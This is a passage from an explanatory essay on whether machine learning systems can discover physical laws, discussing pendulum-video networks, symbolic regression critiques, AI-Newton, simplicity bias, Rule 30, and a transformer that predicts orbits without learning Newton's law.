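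The researchers then looked at four variables that the network was using. Two corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but nothing matched well. They still believed that the four variables were a valid set because the network was predicting accurately. For films of systems without a known answer, the program gave 8 variables for a lava lamp, 8 for an inflatable "air dancer" and 24 for a fire. When the researchers restarted the program, the number of variables stayed the same but the variables themselves changed.

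Lipson thinks some phenomena may look complicated only because people describe them with the wrong variables. That is plausible, but variables that predict well don't always give a short law. Take a pendulum with small swings, with angle θ and angular velocity ω. In suitable units, its law is:

dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = −θ

Now replace these variables with u = θ + ω³ and v = ω. Anyone who knows u and v can recover θ and ω, so the new pair contains exactly the same information, and a network could predict from it just as well. But the law becomes:

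du/dt = v + 3v⁵ − 3uv² and dv/dt = v³ − u

There are infinitely many such pairs, and most give even longer laws. Training a network only to predict doesn't favor θ and ω, which is why each restart could produce different variables. A symbolic regression program might therefore face a much harder search with the network's variables than with the usual ones.

Later work made the variables more familiar by restricting what the network could choose. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) found that without such restrictions the network's variables formed a disorganized space, and that requiring them to change smoothly gave more coherent motion. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) also obtained variables that change continuously, where the earlier method's variables jumped during a film. For a single pendulum, one of them tracked the angle of the arm.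 The new method also estimated the number of variables more accurately than the 2022 one:

| System | Usual number of variables | 2022 method | 2024 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Elastic pendulum | 6 | 4.46 | 6.00 |

In one study the 2022 method estimated 4.7 variables for the double pendulum, and in the other it estimated 3.5. The researchers could accept 4.7 as close because they already knew the correct number was 4. The correct number for a fire is unknown, so nobody can check the method's estimate of 24 this way.

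People chose smoothness partly as a matter of taste, but the choice also has a mathematical basis. Differential equations describe continuous change, so a variable that jumps cannot easily appear in one. A machine looking for a short law of motion would need a similar restriction even if nobody wanted to understand the result.

### What people build in

Many machines that seem to discover laws independently depend on choices people made beforehand. An early example is BACON, a program that received columns of planetary distances and periods and had only to combine them. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, argue that programs like BACON skip perception, the process of turning a mass of raw information into a useful description. One defence is that researchers could later add a separate module to supply the description. Chalmers and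 colleagues reply that perception can't be separated from the rest of thought, even in principle.

The pendulum example partly supports their reply. A module that finds variables by prediction alone could return u and v as easily as θ and ω. To favor θ and ω, it must be designed with the next stage's search for a short law in mind. But the smoothness restriction shows that a module can take account of the next stage in a fairly crude way, so separating the stages may be less hopeless than they claim.

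The search criterion can also contain knowledge of physics. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson reported in *Science* that their program had found the laws of several mechanical systems, including a double pendulum, from motion-tracking data and without prior knowledge of physics. A 2023 review, *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data*, repeats the claim that the program had no such knowledge, but Hillar and Sommer (2012) dispute it in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*.

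Schmidt and Lipson's program looked for a formula f whose value stays the same as the system moves. Many useless formulas do this, such as 5 + x − x, so the program needed a stricter test. It used f to predict how fast one variable changes relative to another, dx/dy, and compared the prediction with the data. For systems with more than two variables, the published prediction is:

(∂f/∂y + ∂f/∂x · dx/dy) / (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂y · dy/dx)

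Here ∂f/∂x is the rate at which f changes when only x changes. The top of this fraction equals the bottom multiplied by dx/dy, because dy/dx × dx/dy = 1. The prediction is therefore dx/dy for any f, so every formula gets a perfect score. Hillar and Sommer concluded that the program must have used a different criterion from the published one.

They reconstructed what it probably was. Let x be a position, v the velocity and a the acceleration. The criterion then rewards formulas for which one of these holds:

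v · ∂f/∂x + a · ∂f/∂v = 0, or v · ∂f/∂x − a · ∂f/∂v = 0

The version with the plus sign holds if f is the energy of a mass on a spring, and the version with the minus sign holds if f is the Lagrangian, the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. For a kinetic energy of ½mv² and a potential energy V, the version with the minus sign reduces to ma = −dV/dx, Newton's second law. The person who chooses the sign therefore chooses which quantity the program will find.

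Hillar and Sommer conclude that the criterion directly incorporates laws of physics. Their conclusion is weaker for systems with a single moving part, where the plus version requires only that f be constant over time, which assumes very little. With several parts, the condition has to hold for the variables of one part alone, which a constant total doesn't guarantee. Hillar and Sommer trace this extra requirement to Hamilton's equations, a standard formulation of mechanics. Their reconstruction may also explain why the program found the energy of the double pendulum but not its Lagrangian, since the minus version fails when the kinetic energy has a more complicated form. But they inferred the criterion from its results, and *Science* rejected their comment.

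A more recent program, *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025), starts with much less. Its data came from 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes, and included positions and times but no masses, forces or energies. The program defines such concepts itself. It defines velocity as the rate of change of position, and one of its definitions of a ball's mass is how far the ball stretches a certain spring when hanging from it.

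When a law works in several experiments but fails in a new one, the program tries to repair it by adding simple terms. For example, it found that elastic collisions conserve kinetic energy, but that rule fails when a spring is involved, so the program added a term for the energy stored in the spring. After up to 1,200 rounds, it had defined about 90 concepts and found about 50 general laws on average, including Newton's second law and the conservation of energy.

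This is an advance on BACON, because the program worked out which quantities to use. Fang and colleagues still supplied a good deal of prior knowledge of physics, though they describe the program as having none. It can use only algebra and differentiation, the operations Newton needed. People had already divided the world into balls, springs and planes, and had chosen experiments that show those objects' properties clearly. A program can define mass by hanging a ball from a spring only if someone has included that experiment. The repair strategy also suits mechanics particularly well, because a system's total energy is often a sum of simple terms.

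The data for prediction networks also reflect human choices. AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that biologists had measured over about fifty years, and its designers gave it sets of related sequences because biologists knew that these contain hints about which parts of a protein touch. Forecasting networks learn from an archive of past weather that combines observations with the output of a physics-based model, which fills the gaps where nobody took measurements. The training data therefore already incorporate some of the known laws.

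A machine could still find something that people could not. Biologists supplied the sequences but could not have predicted the shapes from them. But machines have done best where people had already collected plenty of data, and undiscovered laws may be concentrated where people have collected little.

### Networks also prefer simple functions

Even a network with millions of adjustable numbers, or weights, may have some of the same bias toward simplicity that people have. A function that takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer has 128 possible input combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If a network with random weights were equally likely to compute any of them, drawing new weights repeatedly would in practice almost certainly never produce the same function twice.

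According to *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024), experiments found that random, untrained networks are biased towards simple yes-or-no functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) explains this by treating a network as a procedure that turns a list of weights into a function. Because the procedure is much simpler than a typical complicated function, many different lists of weights tend to produce the same simple functions. The paper gives several conditions for this effect and acknowledges that researchers don't fully understand when one of them holds.

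This bias helps networks make good predictions on new data, because most real data have fairly simple patterns. It is also a reason to expect networks to do well on the same regularities that people find easy, which supports step 3. But a function that is simple for a network need not have a short formula, as protein structure shows. Conversely, sin(1000x) has only four symbols, but networks usually learn such rapid oscillations slowly.

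A short rule can also be hard for everybody. One example is Rule 30, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram studied in the 1980s. It acts on a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell takes the colour of its left neighbour, or the opposite colour if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. If the row starts with a single black cell in the middle, that cell's colours run black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continue with no obvious pattern.

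Someone who could see every cell would find this rule easily, because there are only eight combinations of three neighbouring colours to check, but the middle cell alone would look like a series of coin tosses. The 2018 paper on simplicity bias predicts that networks will fail in the same way on the output of a good random-number generator, even though a short program produces it. How hard the rule is to find depends on which quantities the investigator can observe, as with the hidden quantities in the randomly generated systems described earlier.

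Wolfram also argues that for many processes, no person or machine can get the answer with much less work than the process itself does. Following the rule for 1,000 steps to find the middle cell's colour takes about half a million updates of individual cells.

If Wolfram is right, no machine will find a formula that jumps ahead in these cases, however much data it has. This limits prediction from a law more than discovery of the law. Rule 30 is itself a law, and anyone who knows it can predict the next row. But many effective laws are shortcuts of this kind, which predict the large-scale result without following the finer steps. Where no shortcut exists, there is no such law for people or machines to discover.

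### Orbits without a force law

A machine can also predict very well without having found the law behind its data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with planetary orbits. The researchers used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the planets and the star at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next position. It had 109 million weights and learned from 20 billion numbers.

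The network predicted positions almost perfectly in solar systems outside its training data, with an R² above 0.9999. Vafa and colleagues then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. Anyone who knows Newton's law and the state of the system (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities) can easily calculate these forces. The network's force predictions were poor, even for our own solar system.

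To find out what law the network was following, the researchers gave its force predictions to Cranmer's symbolic regression program, along with the true masses and distances. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none resembling Newton's. In one sample the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. When they did the same with a model that had received the true state directly, the program returned Newton's law every time.

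They also ran a more general test. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should give similar answers for similar states after a little training on a new task. They trained it on 100 small invented tasks in which the right answer depended only on the state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for very similar ones.

The design may make the network look worse than it is. The force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, but its orbit hardly does, and the simulations left out the pull of the planets on each other. In principle, a planet's mass can be worked out from how much its star moves. But Jupiter moves the Sun by only about 0.005 astronomical units, and the network received positions on a grid with steps of about 0.014 astronomical units. It probably had little information about the masses, whereas the model it was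 compared with received them directly. This cannot be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas don't contain the distance, which the network could work out from the positions.

A simpler case in the same study suggests that networks instead learn only what they need to predict the next step. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on records of the board game Othello until about 90% of the moves they predicted were legal. They then trained one to draw the board after each sequence of moves. It often drew the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one.

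Machines can find the law despite the orbit network's mistakes. Pablo Lemos's group recovered Newton's law of gravitation from about thirty years of data on real orbits. *Laws of Nature as Results of a Trade-Off* (Linnemann and Michels, 2025) explains that the group's network assigned a mass to each body and required the forces between bodies to be equal and opposite. Symbolic regression could then extract the formula. The group had effectively given the network Newton's laws of motion and left it to find the law of gravity and the masses.

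Of the two machines, only the one given much of Newton's framework found a law. This is one pair of experiments, with different networks and data, but it fits the earlier pattern. Most of the assumptions that help machines find laws come from laws people already knew. Like priors taken from known formulas, they help most with laws that resemble the known ones.

### Is a network with millions of weights a law?

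The orbit network made accurate predictions in many solar systems, and AlphaFold 2 makes them for many proteins. Whether either has found a law depends on the definition of a law. The one used here sets no limit on length, so it includes the relation between a protein's sequence and its shape.

Hansen and Succi suggest measuring the difference by dividing the number of data points a theory fits by the number of parameters it needs. A theory with more parameters than data could memorise the data. At the other extreme, Newton's law of gravitation has one measured constant, and apples, billiard balls and the Moon all give the same value for it. For the orbit network, the ratio is 20 billion divided by 109 million, or about 180, so the network has compressed its data a good deal and found a real regularity. But Newton's law compresses the same data far more, and it also applies to things outside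 the data.

On this measure, being a law is a matter of degree, but Linnemann and Michels offer a way to set a cutoff. They start from a view associated with the philosopher David Lewis, that the laws of nature are the statements in the best overall summary of the facts. That summary best balances simplicity against strength, which is roughly how much it tells us. Some philosophers object that scientists don't trade one for the other, but first require adequate strength and then look for simplicity.

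Linnemann and Michels answer with an example from symbolic regression, where strength means accuracy. The formulas that a program reports for data on moving bodies, one for each level of complexity, form what economists call a Pareto front, because none is better than another on both counts. Along most of the front, a little more complexity brings a little more accuracy or none. But in two places accuracy jumps. One is at ½mv², the ordinary formula for kinetic energy, and the other is at the longer formula from special relativity:

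mc²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1)

The short formula for kinetic energy, ½mv², is less than 1% too low at a tenth of the speed of light, but at nine-tenths it gives less than a third of the true value. Linnemann and Michels conjecture that laws are the formulas that are much more accurate than any simpler formula. They call the conjecture tentative because it rests on a few results from a young field.

If this is right, the same phenomenon can have several laws. Kepler's third law would count as one law without the planet's mass and another with it. This makes the population of laws larger. It also matters for the selection effect, because people usually find the shorter version first, leaving the longer one undiscovered.

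A large network could also be on the front, if no simpler description were equally accurate. But accuracy usually doesn't jump there, because a network with slightly fewer weights generally predicts only slightly less well. On this account AlphaFold 2 would probably not be a law, even though it might be the simplest thing anyone has that predicts protein shapes so well. Linnemann and Michels say that how much loss of accuracy is too much depends on the context, so the boundary isn't sharp. A biologist who needs a protein's shape might reasonably accept a very long description if the short ones don't work at all.

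The earlier invented example, in which people know 152 of 1,000 laws, shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose nature also contains 1,000 regularities with no short formula, none of which people have found. One machine is the symbolic regression program that resembles people. The other is a network that predicts as well as the true law for half of the laws of every kind and for 60% of the regularities without a short formula.

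| Machine | Known laws | Undiscovered laws with short formulas | All undiscovered regularities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression program | 70% | 20% | 9% |
| Network, judged by its predictions | 50% | 50% | 55% |

If a law must have a short formula, the first two columns are the ones to compare. The program's score on known laws is then 50 points too high, but regularities without a formula don't count against it. If the machine must also state the formula, the network scores zero in every column. If a law doesn't need a formula, the last column applies. The program's score on known laws is then 61 points too high, and the test has ranked the two machines in the wrong order.

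The two kinds of regularity also need different tests. A rediscovery test needs a known formula, but checking a prediction requires only a new measurement. Since 1994 the organisers of a regular competition have given researchers the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, then compared the predicted shapes with the measurements. This test has a selection effect of its own, because it includes only proteins whose shapes laboratories could measure. Proteins that don't form crystals easily, or that have no fixed shape, are under-represented both in the competition and in the data that networks learn from.
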